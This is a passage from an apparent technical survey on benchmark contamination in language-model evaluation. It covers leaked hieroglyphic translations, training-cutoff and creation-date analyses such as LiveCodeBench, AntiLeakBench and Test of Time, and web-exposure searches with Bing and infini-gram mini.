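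### Leaked translations of hieroglyphic texts

A benchmark maker with access to the training data can delete the source documents and measure how the score changes. Toutou, Harb and Basta (2026), in *Data Contamination in Neural Hieroglyphic Translation*, did this for a system that translates Egyptian hieroglyphs into German. An earlier study had reported a score of 61.5 BLEU, which measures from 0 to 100 how closely a translation matches the wording of a reference translation. Toutou and colleagues tested the published model and got 37.0.

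They then compared the 50 test sentences with the 18,669 usable training pairs. Ignoring differences in capitals, punctuation and spacing, they found the German reference translations for 16 of the 50 (32%) in the training data. Thirteen of the 16 were stock phrases from medical texts, such as "Werde getrunken" ("be drunk", an instruction for taking a medicine). Whoever prepared the data had removed duplicates by comparing the hieroglyphs, so two inscriptions with different signs but the same translation could end up one in the training set and the other in the test set. The data was also split by sentence rather than by document, and all 33 documents that supplied test sentences had supplied training sentences too.

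All five models the researchers tested scored higher on the 16 sentences with leaked translations than on the other 34, by 29 to 47 BLEU points. One model, a version of the translation system M2M-100, scored 77.9 on the 16 and 39.2 on the rest. Part of the gap may be due to difficulty, since the leaked translations were shorter, averaging 4.1 words against 5.8 for the others.

To see whether removing the source documents would fix the problem, Toutou and colleagues deleted every training sentence that came from the 33 documents, which was 28.4% of the training data. They trained the M2M-100 model further on the rest and tested it again. Its score on the 16 sentences fell only from 77.9 to 73.3. Eight of the 16 translations were still in the training data because they also occurred in other documents. One, "Werde gekocht" ("be cooked"), occurred 87 times in the original training data, across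 many separate papyri.

The small drop is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers started from a model that had already trained on the deleted sentences and trained it for only 300 more steps at a low learning rate, so it may still have remembered them. The other eight translations no longer had an exact copy in the training data, so if the surviving copies fully explained the model's score, it should have done much worse on those eight. That is unlikely, because the score over all 16 fell by only 4.6 points. The test is also very small, with a 95% confidence interval for the original score of 59.2 to 92.8. A fairer experiment would train a new model from the original M2M-100 without the deleted documents.

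It is also uncertain how much of the high score is undeserved. The hieroglyphs in the 16 sentences overlapped with those in the training data by 88% on average. A model that has learned a common medical phrase and translates it correctly when it appears again has learned some Egyptian. But one of the 16 had no overlap with the hieroglyphs of any training sentence, though its translation was in the training data. For at least 10 of the 16, the same German sentence was also paired in training with almost entirely different signs. A model can therefore produce a leaked translation because the German sentence is common in the training data, while making little use of the inscription.

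These doubts don't affect the finding about surviving copies, which comes from counting sentences in the data. Deleting the documents named in the source field would have left half of the leaked translations in place. The proportion may be lower for other benchmarks, because ancient texts repeat stock phrases unusually often, but any widely reported fact can survive deletion in the same way.

A source field that names one document is therefore a starting point for a search. Toutou and colleagues' catalogue goes further. For each of the 50 test sentences, it lists the document, whether the translation leaked, how often it occurs in the training data and how much the hieroglyphs overlap. They could produce it because they had the complete training set. They recommend splitting such data by document and then removing or limiting repeated translations. The second step would also catch copies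 in documents the source field doesn't mention.

### The case against publishing item-level data

The obvious objection to detailed public records is that they spread the benchmark items. An OpenEval record contains the question, reference answer and model responses together in a format that is easy to download and train on.

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* replies that secrecy also makes contamination harder to prevent. Developers can filter out only the items they know about, and outsiders can question a developer's decontamination claims only if they can see the items and responses. The paper adds that benchmark maintainers can publish some items and withhold others, limit access to registered researchers, or release items after a fixed delay. The paper acknowledges that nobody has yet shown how well these safeguards work in practice.

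The reply is most convincing for benchmarks that are already public. MMLU has been online for years, and keeping its records private now would make it harder to study without making it secret. Further copies can still do harm, because the number of copies affected how much a model gained in the experiments in the previous section. OpenEval also adds new text. It averages about 67 responses per item, and the correct ones can state the answer in many wordings. A filter that searches for the original question could miss a file that contains only the responses.

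The argument about filtering also depends on developers actually filtering. The K2 Team, for example, removed matches only for the benchmarks on which it reports results. Once an item is published, a careful developer can remove it from the training data, but a careless one can train on it, and the benchmark's maker cannot control which happens.

The safeguards for items that are still private all keep some of the text from the public for at least a while, so using them means accepting the objection. They can still be useful, because if a model does much better on the published items than on equally difficult held-back ones, contamination is a possible explanation.

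Benchmark makers can also publish the record without all of the text. *GeopoliticalQA* links to its source reports instead of republishing them, mainly because of copyright. For 13 of its tasks, *DecisionPivot* (2026), a benchmark of decision-making by language models, provides scripts that rebuild the items from official source files and check the result with hashes. This reduces the number of ready-made copies in circulation, but anyone who runs the scripts can still post the items.

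The fields that make a source easy to check also reveal the most about the answer. In the Ostrey record, the evidence field contains both dates and the derivation field explains how to combine them, so publishing the two gives away the answer even if the question stays private. The benchmark's maker could publish the creation date, licence and content hash, and share the source, evidence and derivation only with auditors. Other evaluators would then have to trust the auditors' report that the source supports the answer.

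## Creation dates and training cutoffs

A model cannot have trained on a question written after its developer finished collecting data. Some evaluators therefore test a model only on items created after its training cutoff. Others compare its accuracy on older and newer items, and treat lower accuracy on the newer ones as a sign that the older ones leaked. Both methods require the item's creation date and the model's training cutoff, and both dates are less certain than they look.

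### Inferring leakage from a drop in accuracy

LiveCodeBench is a collection of programming problems from the contest sites LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces, each with its release date. *LiveCodeBench* (2024), the paper that introduced it, reports that DeepSeek-Instruct-33B's accuracy fell sharply on LeetCode problems published after August 2023, just before the model's release. GPT-4o's accuracy fell on problems from November 2023 onwards, the month the paper gives as that model's cutoff. Other recent models showed no such change over the same months, so harder problems are an unlikely explanation. The drops also occurred mainly on LeetCode problems, which would fit a leak specific to that site, such as the solutions its users post on GitHub.

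The comparison can be written as

A_old − A_new = E + H

where A_old and A_new are the model's accuracy on items from before and after its cutoff, E is the number of points that exposure added on the older items, and H is how much harder the newer items are for a model that has seen neither group. The evaluator wants to know E but observes only the sum. If a model scores 60% on older items and 50% on newer ones, leakage might account for all 10 points or for only 4 of them. Treating the whole drop as leakage requires four assumptions:

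- The item dates are correct.
- The model's cutoff is correct.
- The older and newer items are equally difficult.
- The content of the newer items was not already available before the cutoff.

### The four dates of an item

A single "date" field can refer to several events. The invented Ostrey lighthouse question from the previous section has four dates.

| Event | Date for the Ostrey item | What follows if the model's training data ends earlier |
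|---|---|---|
| The fact became true | March 1931 | The model can only have guessed or predicted the answer |
| The source appeared | 1932, when the harbour board published its report | The model did not train on the report |
| Someone wrote the item | 12 May 2026 | The model did not train on the question |
| The benchmark's maker released the item | Not yet released | The model did not train on a public copy |

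A model trained in 2025 may well have trained on the report used to write a 2026 question, even though it cannot have trained on the question itself. An evaluator who sees only "2026" might miss this and conclude that the item is safe to use with that model.

The same problem affects questions drawn from dated news. For *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) had a language model draft 8,415 questions from news articles, then checked them by hand and kept 1,713. One rejected question, dated April 2022, asked which horse had won the 2021 Grand National. A model with a January 2022 cutoff could have answered it from memory, even though the question's date is after the cutoff.

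Agencies publish official statistics some time after the period they describe, and often revise them later. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026), a test of financial knowledge, dates each question by when the fact became public, so September figures released in October count as October facts. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scores answers against the first published value, because a later revision is a different fact with a later date.

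### How accurate stated cutoffs are

Developers use "cutoff" to mean different things. For Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic gives February 2025 as the end of the model's reliable knowledge and July 2025 as the end of its training data. An evaluator who used the February date would treat an item published in April 2025 as unseen, although the model may have trained on it.

Li and colleagues measured when ten models' knowledge ends. They wrote 200 four-option questions for each month from January 2023 to September 2026 and had the models answer without tools. They then fitted a curve to each model's monthly accuracy, which stays at a high level, declines in a straight line, and levels off at a low level. They took the first month at the low level as the end of the model's knowledge.

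| Model | Stated knowledge cutoff | Measured boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 | February 2025 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | June 2026 | June 2026 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 | March 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | June 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 February 2026 | June 2026 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | None found | March 2026 |

The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol is uncertain. When the researchers resampled the questions, the boundary usually fell between March and June, though even March is later than the stated date. Knowledge also fades over several months rather than ending on a single date. Haiku 5.5's accuracy began to fall in October 2025 and reached its low level eight months later.

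Other tests have found knowledge ending well before the stated cutoff. In *HindsightBench*, Jia (2026) asked 15 models to recall what happened after given dates and found effective cutoffs up to eight months earlier than the developers' dates. Meta states a December 2023 cutoff for Llama 3.3 70B. Qian and colleagues found that the model's knowledge of exact prices, interest rates and other economic figures ended in mid-2021. Pęzik and colleagues tested it on news events and found drops in February and September 2023. A model can recall a widely reported event but not that month's mortgage rate, so these results are compatible. Each test shows where one kind of knowledge ends, which may be long before the training data does.

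In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) traced part of the gap to the training data. They measured how well open models predicted monthly versions of 5,000 Wikipedia articles, expecting each model to best predict the version it saw most. The RedPajama models had trained on a March 2023 copy of Wikipedia but best predicted versions from 2019. Recent web crawls contain many old pages, and deduplication software had missed near-copies of older versions. When developers use language models to rewrite old text for training, its age becomes even harder to trace.

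Evaluators often take models' training cutoffs from second-hand sources. Pęzik and colleagues list August 2024 for Gemma 3, citing Google, while *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (2026) lists March 2024, citing a blog. *Re-Search* (2026) uses Jia's estimate for Qwen3.6 because the developer gives no date. Asking the model is no more reliable. Grok 4's answer was November 2023, a year before the cutoff its developer declares.

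If the older and newer items are equally difficult, an error in the training cutoff tends to hide leakage, whichever direction it goes. A cutoff that is too early puts items the model was trained on into the "new" group and raises that group's score, while one that is too late puts items it wasn't trained on into the "old" group and lowers that group's score.

### Checking whether newer items are harder

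Evaluators can estimate H by giving the same items to people or models that cannot have benefited from the leak. Li and colleagues used four Qwen2.5 models released before any of the months in the comparison, so they could not have been trained on the answers. Their accuracy still fell by 3 to 5 points between the first four months and the last four. Gemini 3.8 Flash's accuracy fell by 10.1 points over its period and the older models' by 3.9, so changing difficulty doesn't explain the remaining 6.2 points. The correction hardly matters for GPT-5.6 Sol, because its accuracy fell by 46.8 points and the older models' by 3.3.

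*Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) takes the opposite approach for LiveCodeBench, using control models with training cutoffs later than the benchmark's newest problem. These models could have trained on every problem, so the study attributes any decline in their scores on later problems to harder contests, and it finds that later contests are harder. Subtracting this decline gave a leakage estimate of 5.1 points for DeepSeek-V3-0324, with a confidence interval from −1.3 to 11.5. The gap was larger when the researchers split the problems at April or May 2024 than at the model's July 2024 cutoff, so they did not claim to have detected a leak. The control models may have seen older problems more often, because people have had more time to copy them, so subtracting the control models' decline could also remove some of the leakage.

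Human forecasters can serve as a control because their performance doesn't depend on any model's training. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) compares language models with forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus, using the Brier score. This is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower is better. The people scored 0.232 on questions from before the models' cutoffs and 0.243 on later ones, counting only forecasts from each question's first two weeks. The models' scores worsened from 0.11 to 0.24. GPT-5.1's score worsened abruptly at September 2024 and DeepSeek-V3.2's at January 2025, each at its own cutoff. A general change in question difficulty would have affected both models at the same time.

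### New questions about old content

LiveBench applies LiveCodeBench's approach to other subjects, with recent questions from mathematics competitions, coding sites, research papers and news articles. Wu, Pan and colleagues (2024) object in *AntiLeakBench* that neither benchmark checks whether a new question contains anything new. An exam board may reuse an old problem. Even a new fact may be easy to guess from an old one. Qian and colleagues found that for 47% of their numerical facts, a model could pick the right option by choosing the one closest to the previous month's value, and they left those facts out when measuring knowledge.

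AntiLeakBench builds questions from facts that changed after a model's training cutoff. It finds them in Wikidata, a public database that stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, often with start and end dates. The software looks for relations whose object changed after the cutoff, such as the footballer Lionel Messi's club, which changed from Paris Saint-Germain to Inter Miami, and discards cases where the object changed back. It then finds a version of the relevant Wikipedia article from after the change, checks that the summary names both Messi and Inter Miami, and fills in a question template. The model receives the article with the question. Human checkers found more than 96% of the answers and articles correct.

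Wu and colleagues call the items "strictly contamination-free", but that depends on both the model's training cutoff and the start date in Wikidata. Clubs often announce a signing weeks before the contract starts, so training data that ends between the announcement and the start date could already include the answer.

The researchers found that most of the 12 models they tested did worse on facts from after their cutoffs, and they conclude that contamination had inflated the earlier scores. Interference from outdated knowledge could also explain the drop. What the model learned in training matches the article in the prompt when the fact is older, but when the fact is newer, the model may have learned the previous answer, which contradicts the article. In the multiple-choice version, Mistral-Nemo's share of correct answers fell from 91.0% to 85.5%, while its share of outdated answers rose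 from 6.4% to 13.3%. Outdated answers rose by more than correct ones fell, so interference could account for the whole drop. Some models also started to decline before their cutoffs, perhaps because the web did not yet have much text about the latest events.

### Dated benchmarks in 2026

A dated benchmark can support these comparisons only while its newest items are newer than the models' training cutoffs. LiveCodeBench no longer meets that condition for current models. Its latest public release on 10 July 2026 was version 6, which has 1,055 problems from May 2023 to April 2025, according to the reference site systems-analysis.ru. GPT-6 Astra's stated cutoff is a year after the newest problem, so every problem falls in its "old" group. The scores also no longer distinguish the best models. The *LiveCodeBench* page of Vals AI, a testing company, shows a top score of 90.52% on 1 September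 2026, and the company no longer runs the test on new models.

The facts in AntiLeakBench's published experiments stop at August 2024, so anyone testing a current model would have to run the benchmark's software on a newer copy of Wikidata. This needs no human annotators, which is its main practical advantage over LiveBench, whose new questions take a lot of human work. FinCutBench is planned to grow by 200 questions every month.

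### "Test of Time"

In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2026) kept the source material the same and changed the type of question. They collected 20,277 mathematics and physics papers posted on the preprint server arXiv from May 2023 to June 2025. OpenAI's o4-mini turned theorems from the papers into questions that take several steps to solve and have one definite answer. After automatic filtering, people rejected 47 of the remaining 1,690 questions, which left 1,643 from 1,098 papers. The researchers gave these to eight models, two each from DeepSeek, OpenAI, Google and Meta, with training cutoffs between October 2023 and January 2025.

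Accuracy rose by an average of 2.19 percentage points after each model's cutoff (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 3.78). It should have fallen if training on the papers had helped and difficulty had stayed constant. All eight models did better on the newer physics questions, and six did better on the newer mathematics questions. The interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation assumes the 16 results are independent. The models answered the same questions, so a batch of easy ones would have raised all their scores together.

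The researchers suggest that later papers may have produced easier questions. In the notation above, E + H = −2.19. Exposure could have added nothing while the newer questions were 2.19 points easier, or it could have added 3 points while the newer questions were 5.19 points easier. The study had no control that could separate the two effects.

The researchers then removed five terms from each paper's abstract to make cloze (fill-in-the-blank) questions. They tested three of the eight models on 400 of the papers, and three other models on papers from RealMath, an earlier benchmark. The table gives the percentage of blanks that a judging model marked correct.

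| Model | Papers | Before cutoff | After cutoff | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | New set | 49.70 | 49.00 | −0.70 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | New set | 40.00 | 37.70 | −2.30 |
| Llama 4 Scout | New set | 34.20 | 32.70 | −1.50 |
| GPT-4o-mini | RealMath | 33.86 | 30.03 | −3.83 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | RealMath | 48.14 | 42.89 | −5.25 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | RealMath | 45.07 | 41.53 | −3.54 |

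Two measures of word overlap also fell in 11 of 12 cases. Some of these declines, such as o4-mini's 0.7 points, are small enough to be chance. But all three models tested on the new set had improved after their cutoffs on the generated questions, in both subjects. Both tests used the same stated cutoffs, so errors in those dates probably don't explain the contrast. Cloze questions are also an imperfect test of recall. In one abstract, the word missing before "Schur process" is "symplectic", which appears in the same phrase a few sentences later.

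Rewriting existing questions had a similar effect. The researchers had o4-mini change the names, settings and test values in 400 LiveCodeBench problems while keeping the same algorithm. For instance, a task about finding two numbers in an array that add up to a target became one about finding two weights with a given total. GPT-4 and GPT-4o had done worse on the newer original problems than on the older ones, but showed no clear drop on the rewritten versions.

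The results for multiple-choice questions about events listed on Wikipedia were more mixed. After rewording, GPT-3.5-turbo's post-cutoff change shrank from −2.65 to −0.62 points, and GPT-4's went from −1.04 to +2.81. GPT-4o-mini's went only from −7.59 to −4.99, so about two-thirds of its drop remained. That is not surprising, since answering a reworded question still requires knowledge of the event.

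To study the link between a question and its source directly, Zhang and colleagues used OLMo 2 7B Instruct, a model with public training data. They chose 40 papers from that data and wrote one cloze question and one generated question for each. They then used influence functions, which estimate how the probability of an answer would change if one training document had counted slightly more:

I(z) ≈ −∇f(θ)ᵀ (G + λI)⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

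Here z is the document, θ is the model's weights, f is the log-probability of the answer and L is the training loss on the document. G approximates the curvature of the loss, and the small constant λ, multiplied by the identity matrix I, keeps the calculation stable. A document has a large influence if training on it moves the weights in a direction that makes the answer much more likely.

The researchers ranked documents from a sample of 10,000 that included the 40 papers. The source paper ranked first for 31 of the 40 cloze questions (77.5%) but only 7 of the 40 generated ones (17.5%). It ranked in the top three for all 40 cloze questions and 10 of the generated ones (25%).

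Much of this difference is unsurprising, because a cloze question repeats most of the abstract word for word. But 17.5% is far above the one in 10,000 expected by chance, so some generated questions kept a strong connection to their source. The ranking shows that rewriting can hide most of the connection to a document that was certainly in the training data, and Zhang and colleagues state that a lack of decay does not mean a lack of contamination. The ranking doesn't show whether the model answered any question correctly because of the paper.

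### What a date can rule out

A date is most reliable for ruling out direct exposure. The writer of the Ostrey question finished it on 12 May 2026. Llama 3.3 70B cannot have been trained on it, because Meta published the model's weights in December 2024. Claude Haiku 4.5 is available only through online services, so the same conclusion depends on Anthropic's statement that the training data ends in July 2025 and on the company not having updated the model since.

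GPT-6 Astra's stated knowledge cutoff is 30 April 2026, 12 days before the Ostrey question was created. But OpenAI discloses that it collected some of the training data as late as 6 August. The question's maker had tested two commercial models with it in June, so the creation date does not rule out exposure through those tests. A recent creation date also offers no protection if the model can search the web during the test.

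If a model's accuracy on items ordered by creation date drops at its own training cutoff, and a suitable control shows no similar drop, some of the older items or their source material probably helped the model. The drop doesn't identify which items helped, so an evaluator cannot use it to label a single item as leaked.

The absence of a drop is much weaker evidence, even when every date is correct. If 5% of the older items leaked and exposure raised accuracy on those by 40 points, the older group's average would rise by only 2 points. Li and colleagues' control models declined by more than that, 3 to 5 points, with no exposure.

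## Measuring an item's exposure on the web

A creation date gives the earliest time an item could have leaked. A web-exposure label shows whether the item's text has since appeared on public web pages. An evaluator checks this by searching the live web with a search engine or by searching a fixed collection of saved pages. The label is indirect evidence of leakage because the evaluator has not searched the training data.

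### Searching the live web

Li, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *An Open-Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models*, audited six multiple-choice benchmarks by searching Bing for each question followed by its correct answer, without the wrong options. For the invented ferry problem, the query would be the problem followed by "63".

They then compared the pages Bing returned with the query using METEOR, a measure of word overlap that tolerates inserted phrases and different word endings. A page counted as a match if it contained more than about three-quarters of the query's words, in roughly the same order, within a passage no more than twice as long as the query. Common Crawl, a nonprofit that saves billions of web pages and supplies much of the training text for language models, also had to have archived the page. For each model, they searched only for pages from 2017 to the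 end of its training data, or to its release if they didn't know that date.

The Common Crawl check searched for the page's address, not its text. If Common Crawl saved a page in 2019 and somebody added the question to it in 2022, the page could pass the check even though the saved copy didn't contain the question.

Nobody can repeat this audit exactly, because Microsoft retired the Bing search API on 11 August 2025. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran et al., 2026) uses Google's search API instead and has GPT-5 judge whether the results contain the item. The paper compares the tool's labels for 229 questions with labels from people who had searched for the questions on four search engines. When the tool labelled an item as online, the people agreed 86% of the time. But the reported scores imply that it found only about 56% of the items that people had found, mainly because Google's API returns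 only some of the results shown on Google's website. With Brave's search API, the tool was right 54% of the time, no better than labelling every item as online.

A live search can give good evidence that an item is online, but failing to find the item is much weaker evidence that it is absent. Search engines limit the length of queries, which rules out items with long passages, and their results change from day to day. A search of a fixed collection of pages gives the same result every time, but it misses any page outside the collection.

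### Matches with and without the answer

Li and colleagues recorded whether each matching page contained only the question or also the correct answer. The table gives the percentage of items in each group, based on a search up to October 2023.

| Benchmark | Question only | Question and answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-Eval (Chinese exams) | 5.1 | 40.6 | 45.8 |
| MMLU | 4.8 | 24.3 | 29.1 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 4.5 | 24.1 | 28.7 |
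| HellaSwag | 0.4 | 12.0 | 12.4 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.2 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| WinoGrande | 0.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The three benchmarks made from exams have the highest rates, since people share and discuss exam questions online. People wrote new sentences for WinoGrande.

A page with both the question and the answer is the greater concern, because a model can learn to connect the two. To estimate the effect, Li and colleagues compared each model's accuracy on items found with their answers to its accuracy on items not found at all. Yi 6B, a model trained on Chinese and English, scored 81.2% on the C-Eval items found with answers and 67.2% on the clean ones, a gap of 14 points. On HellaSwag, Llama 2 70B had a gap of 7 points. These are the paper's main figures for inflation, but the gaps varied widely across all 15 models, from −4.4 to +8.7 points on HellaSwag and from about −2 to +3 on MMLU.

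The gap measures inflation only if the two groups of items are equally hard, and the MMLU results suggest they are not. All 15 models did worse on questions found online without answers than on clean ones, 11 by more than 10 points. Training on a question is unlikely to make a model that much worse at answering it. The researchers suggest that these questions had no posted solutions because they were harder. If so, the questions with posted solutions may be easier than average, and their gaps would overstate the effect of exposure.

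Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, which the researchers treat as English-only, provide a rough control for C-Eval. Their gaps on the same items were +2.3 and −1.1 points, so easier questions probably don't explain all of Yi's 14-point gap. However, a model with weak Chinese may also do badly on questions that are easy for Yi.

Li and colleagues also checked their labels against Meta's own search of the Llama 2 training data. Meta had reported contamination of 8.4% for HellaSwag and 11% for MMLU, and the web search gave 8.3% and 9.7%. The totals are close, but the two searches may not have flagged the same items.

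### Searching a fixed corpus with infini-gram mini

*Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) makes 83 terabytes of text searchable. The text comes from two training collections and seven Common Crawl archives from January to July 2025. The collections are the Pile, from 2020, and DCLM-baseline, a filtered selection of web pages saved up to 2022.

Reading all this text for every query would take far too long, so the system uses an index that lists every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. For the word "banana", the entries are "a", "ana", "anana", "banana", "na" and "nana". Entries that begin with the same search string are next to each other, so the system can count them without reading the text. To count "ana", it works backward from the last letter. It first finds the three entries that begin with "a", then the two that begin with "na", and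 finally the two that begin with "ana". The system stores the list and the text in a compressed form called an FM-index, which takes up 44% as much space as the original text.

To label a benchmark item, the researchers:

1. Take the text of the question, or the passage if the benchmark tests reading comprehension.
2. Starting at each word in turn, cut out the next 50 characters, including spaces and punctuation.
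3. Search the corpus for each of these substrings.
4. Divide the number of substrings found at least once by the total number. The result is η, the share of substrings found.
5. Label the item clean if η is below 20%, suspicious if it is at least 20% but below 80%, and dirty if it is 80% or more.

The ferry problem reads, "A ferry carries 36 cars on its first crossing and 9 fewer on its second. How many cars does it carry in all?" It has 108 characters and yields 13 substrings, the first starting at "A ferry" and the last at "on its second". The table shows what the result would be if the corpus contained one related page.

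| Page in the corpus | Substrings found | η | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| An exact copy of the problem | 13 of 13 | 100% | Dirty |
| A copy with "less" in place of "fewer" | 3 of 13 | 23% | Suspicious |
| The pupil's post: "Stuck on this: a ferry carries 36 cars on its first crossing and 9 fewer on its second. Is it 63?" | 4 of 13 | 31% | Suspicious |
| A reworded post: "a boat takes 36 cars over, then 27" | 0 of 13 | 0% | Clean |

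In the pupil's post, the first substring fails because the search distinguishes "A" from "a". The next four match, and the other eight fail because they run past the point where the two texts diverge. One changed word causes more failures, because it falls inside 10 of the 13 substrings. Searches that allow for similar words can find some of these copies. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) found 36 leaked items, 1.4% of those checked, that exact search had missed.

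The pupil's post also contains the correct answer, but this doesn't affect η. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o mini sort the matches in three of the collections to find out how often dirty questions appeared with their answers. The percentages below are shares of all dirty items and don't quite add up to 100.

| What the page contains | Pile | DCLM-baseline | January 2025 crawl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and exact answer | 72.5 | 82.6 | 58.0 |
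| Question and answer in other words | 4.5 | 2.1 | 6.2 |
| Question only | 18.1 | 10.9 | 30.2 |
| Unrelated text (a false match) | 3.1 | 1.0 | 3.0 |

GPT-4o mini received only about 850 characters around one match for each item. If the answer was further down the page or on another page, the item would have counted as "question only", so the true share of items with answers may be higher.

### Results for 24 benchmarks

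Infini-gram mini's *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System* is a public bulletin that lists the percentage of dirty items in 24 benchmarks. The percentages are based on a sample of 1,000 items for the larger benchmarks and on every item for the others. The range column covers six Common Crawl archives from January to June 2025.

| Benchmark | Pile | DCLM-baseline | Range in 2025 crawls | June 2025 |
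|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 13.2 | 28.4 | 9.0–13.5 | 9.2 |
| MMLU-Pro | 5.5 | 16.2 | 5.4–7.4 | 6.9 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.4–3.2 | 1.7 |
| AGIEval | 0.8 | 3.1 | 2.7–9.4 | 4.6 |
| GPQA | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.7–2.7 | 2.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.0–0.1 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.3–40.0 | 13.3 |
| GSM8K | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.7–74.2 | 7.3 |
| MATH-500 | 0.6 | 3.2 | 0.6–8.2 | 8.2 |
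| MGSM | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.8–72.8 | 6.0 |
| HumanEval | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0–0.6 | 0.0 |
| HumanEval+ | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0–0.6 | 0.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0–0.2 | 0.0 |
| MBPP | 0.0 | 0.4 | 1.0–1.8 | 1.4 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1.8 | 34.1 | 3.1–11.9 | 4.8 |
| ARC-Easy | 1.3 | 31.7 | 5.4–9.5 | 6.2 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.0–0.2 | 0.1 |
| HellaSwag | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0–0.1 | 0.1 |
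| OpenBookQA | 10.8 | 15.6 | 12.2–30.2 | 12.2 |
| Social IQa | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.1–4.4 | 0.1 |
| WinoGrande | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| CoQA | 8.0 | 18.4 | 7.2–8.8 | 8.8 |
| SQuAD | 2.8 | 40.1 | 1.5–33.0 | 8.5 |

The share of a benchmark's items found to be dirty depends heavily on which collection the researchers searched. For GSM8K, it was 0.7% in the April crawl, 74.2% in May and 7.3% in June. The share for MGSM, which reuses GSM8K problems, rose and fell with it. Each crawl is a new sample of the web, and the share can jump like this when one crawl includes a single file containing the whole benchmark and the next does not.

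Many of the pages behind the May figure may not contain the right answers. Xu and colleagues traced most of GSM8K's dirty items to a dataset on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. The dataset pairs GSM8K questions with deliberately wrong solutions to test whether models can find the mistakes. The researchers didn't sort the May matches by type, so it isn't certain that this dataset caused the jump.

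The bulletin is also well out of date. Its newest results are from June 2025, although the researchers indexed the July crawl too. Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports 2.14 billion pages, about a third of them at addresses that no earlier crawl had visited. Anyone can submit a new benchmark to the bulletin, but an item written in 2026 will look clean because the collection ends in 2025.

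### Phrases that match by chance

Infini-gram mini labelled the CommonsenseQA question "Where do you buy vegetables?" dirty because the same words appear on a page of unrelated practice sentences. The question has only 28 characters, so one ordinary sentence matched all of it. Such false matches made up only 1% to 3% of dirty items, but they will be more common in benchmarks with short questions.

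Some decontamination software guards against such matches. The tool in *Olmo 3* requires a closer match for short texts than for long ones. *MixtureVitae* ignores any run of words that also occurs in the benchmark's training questions, since it is probably part of a template that many questions share.

An evaluator can also estimate how often chance matches occur. *WirelessMathBench-XL* (2025) compares mathematics problems drawn from research papers with an older collection of papers. Problems based on papers from April 2023 or later can't match their own source, because the collection doesn't contain it. The percentage of these problems that the comparison still flags is a rough estimate of the false-match rate. It may be too high, since an earlier paper on the same subject can contain some of the same material.

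### Items built on public passages

Many reading-comprehension items pair a public passage with a new question. For SQuAD and CoQA, infini-gram mini searches only for the passage. The 40.1% figure for SQuAD in DCLM-baseline therefore shows that many SQuAD passages were online, but not whether the questions or answers were. *Excess Separability* (2026) points out that training on an item's source document raises scores through a different mechanism, and to a different degree, than training on the item itself.

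HellaSwag is harder to classify because many of its passages come from the how-to site WikiHow, and the correct ending is the original continuation. A model that trained on the WikiHow article has therefore trained on the answer, even if nobody posted the test item online.

The three methods give different results for this benchmark. Li and colleagues found 12.4% of its items online because they searched for the beginning and the correct ending together. Balepur and colleagues found about 0% because their tool ignores pages that contain the relevant information but not the test question. Infini-gram mini found no dirty items in DCLM-baseline, but 341 of the 1,000 it checked were suspicious. Li and colleagues' count is the most useful of the three for judging whether a model could have learned the right endings, because it includes matches in the original articles.

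A label can avoid this confusion by giving separate results for the passage, the question and the answer. The decontamination software in *K2-Horizon* already splits items this way.

### Pages that appeared too late or that developers removed

The 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, took place after the Pile and DCLM-baseline were complete, so neither contains its problems. By April 2025, 12 of its 30 problems were dirty, and Xu and colleagues found copies on the website that publishes the competition's problems. These pages are a good reason to suspect exposure in a model trained in 2026, but they are irrelevant to a model whose training data ends in 2023.

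Li and colleagues gave each model its own search period. An undated label can't be adjusted for different models, and a new search won't show when a page first contained the question. Archived copies can show this if a crawler saved the page at the right time.

A page that was online before the training data was collected may still be missing from that data. Developers discard most of what they crawl, and some search the rest for benchmark items to remove. For example, the K2 Team may have removed a copy of an MMLU question that is still easy to find online. But most of the matches the team removed were nearly exact copies, so a K2-Horizon model may still have trained on a paraphrase or translation.

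Blocking the websites that a benchmark came from is much less effective. MMLU's makers published a list of source pages for developers to avoid. Li and colleagues found that excluding those pages would have prevented only 1.5% of the leaks they detected, and excluding the entire websites that hosted them would have prevented 21%. The other leaks came from sites not on the list.

### Why the label needs a date and a named corpus

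Presence on the web is neither necessary nor sufficient for exposure. The late and deleted pages show that it isn't sufficient. As for necessity, Infini-gram mini found at most one dirty item among the 164 HumanEval problems in any collection, but *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* found that MiMo-V2.5-Base could recite most of the problems. No collection contained more than one dirty item from SWE-bench Verified either, while StarCoder's training data contained 53.

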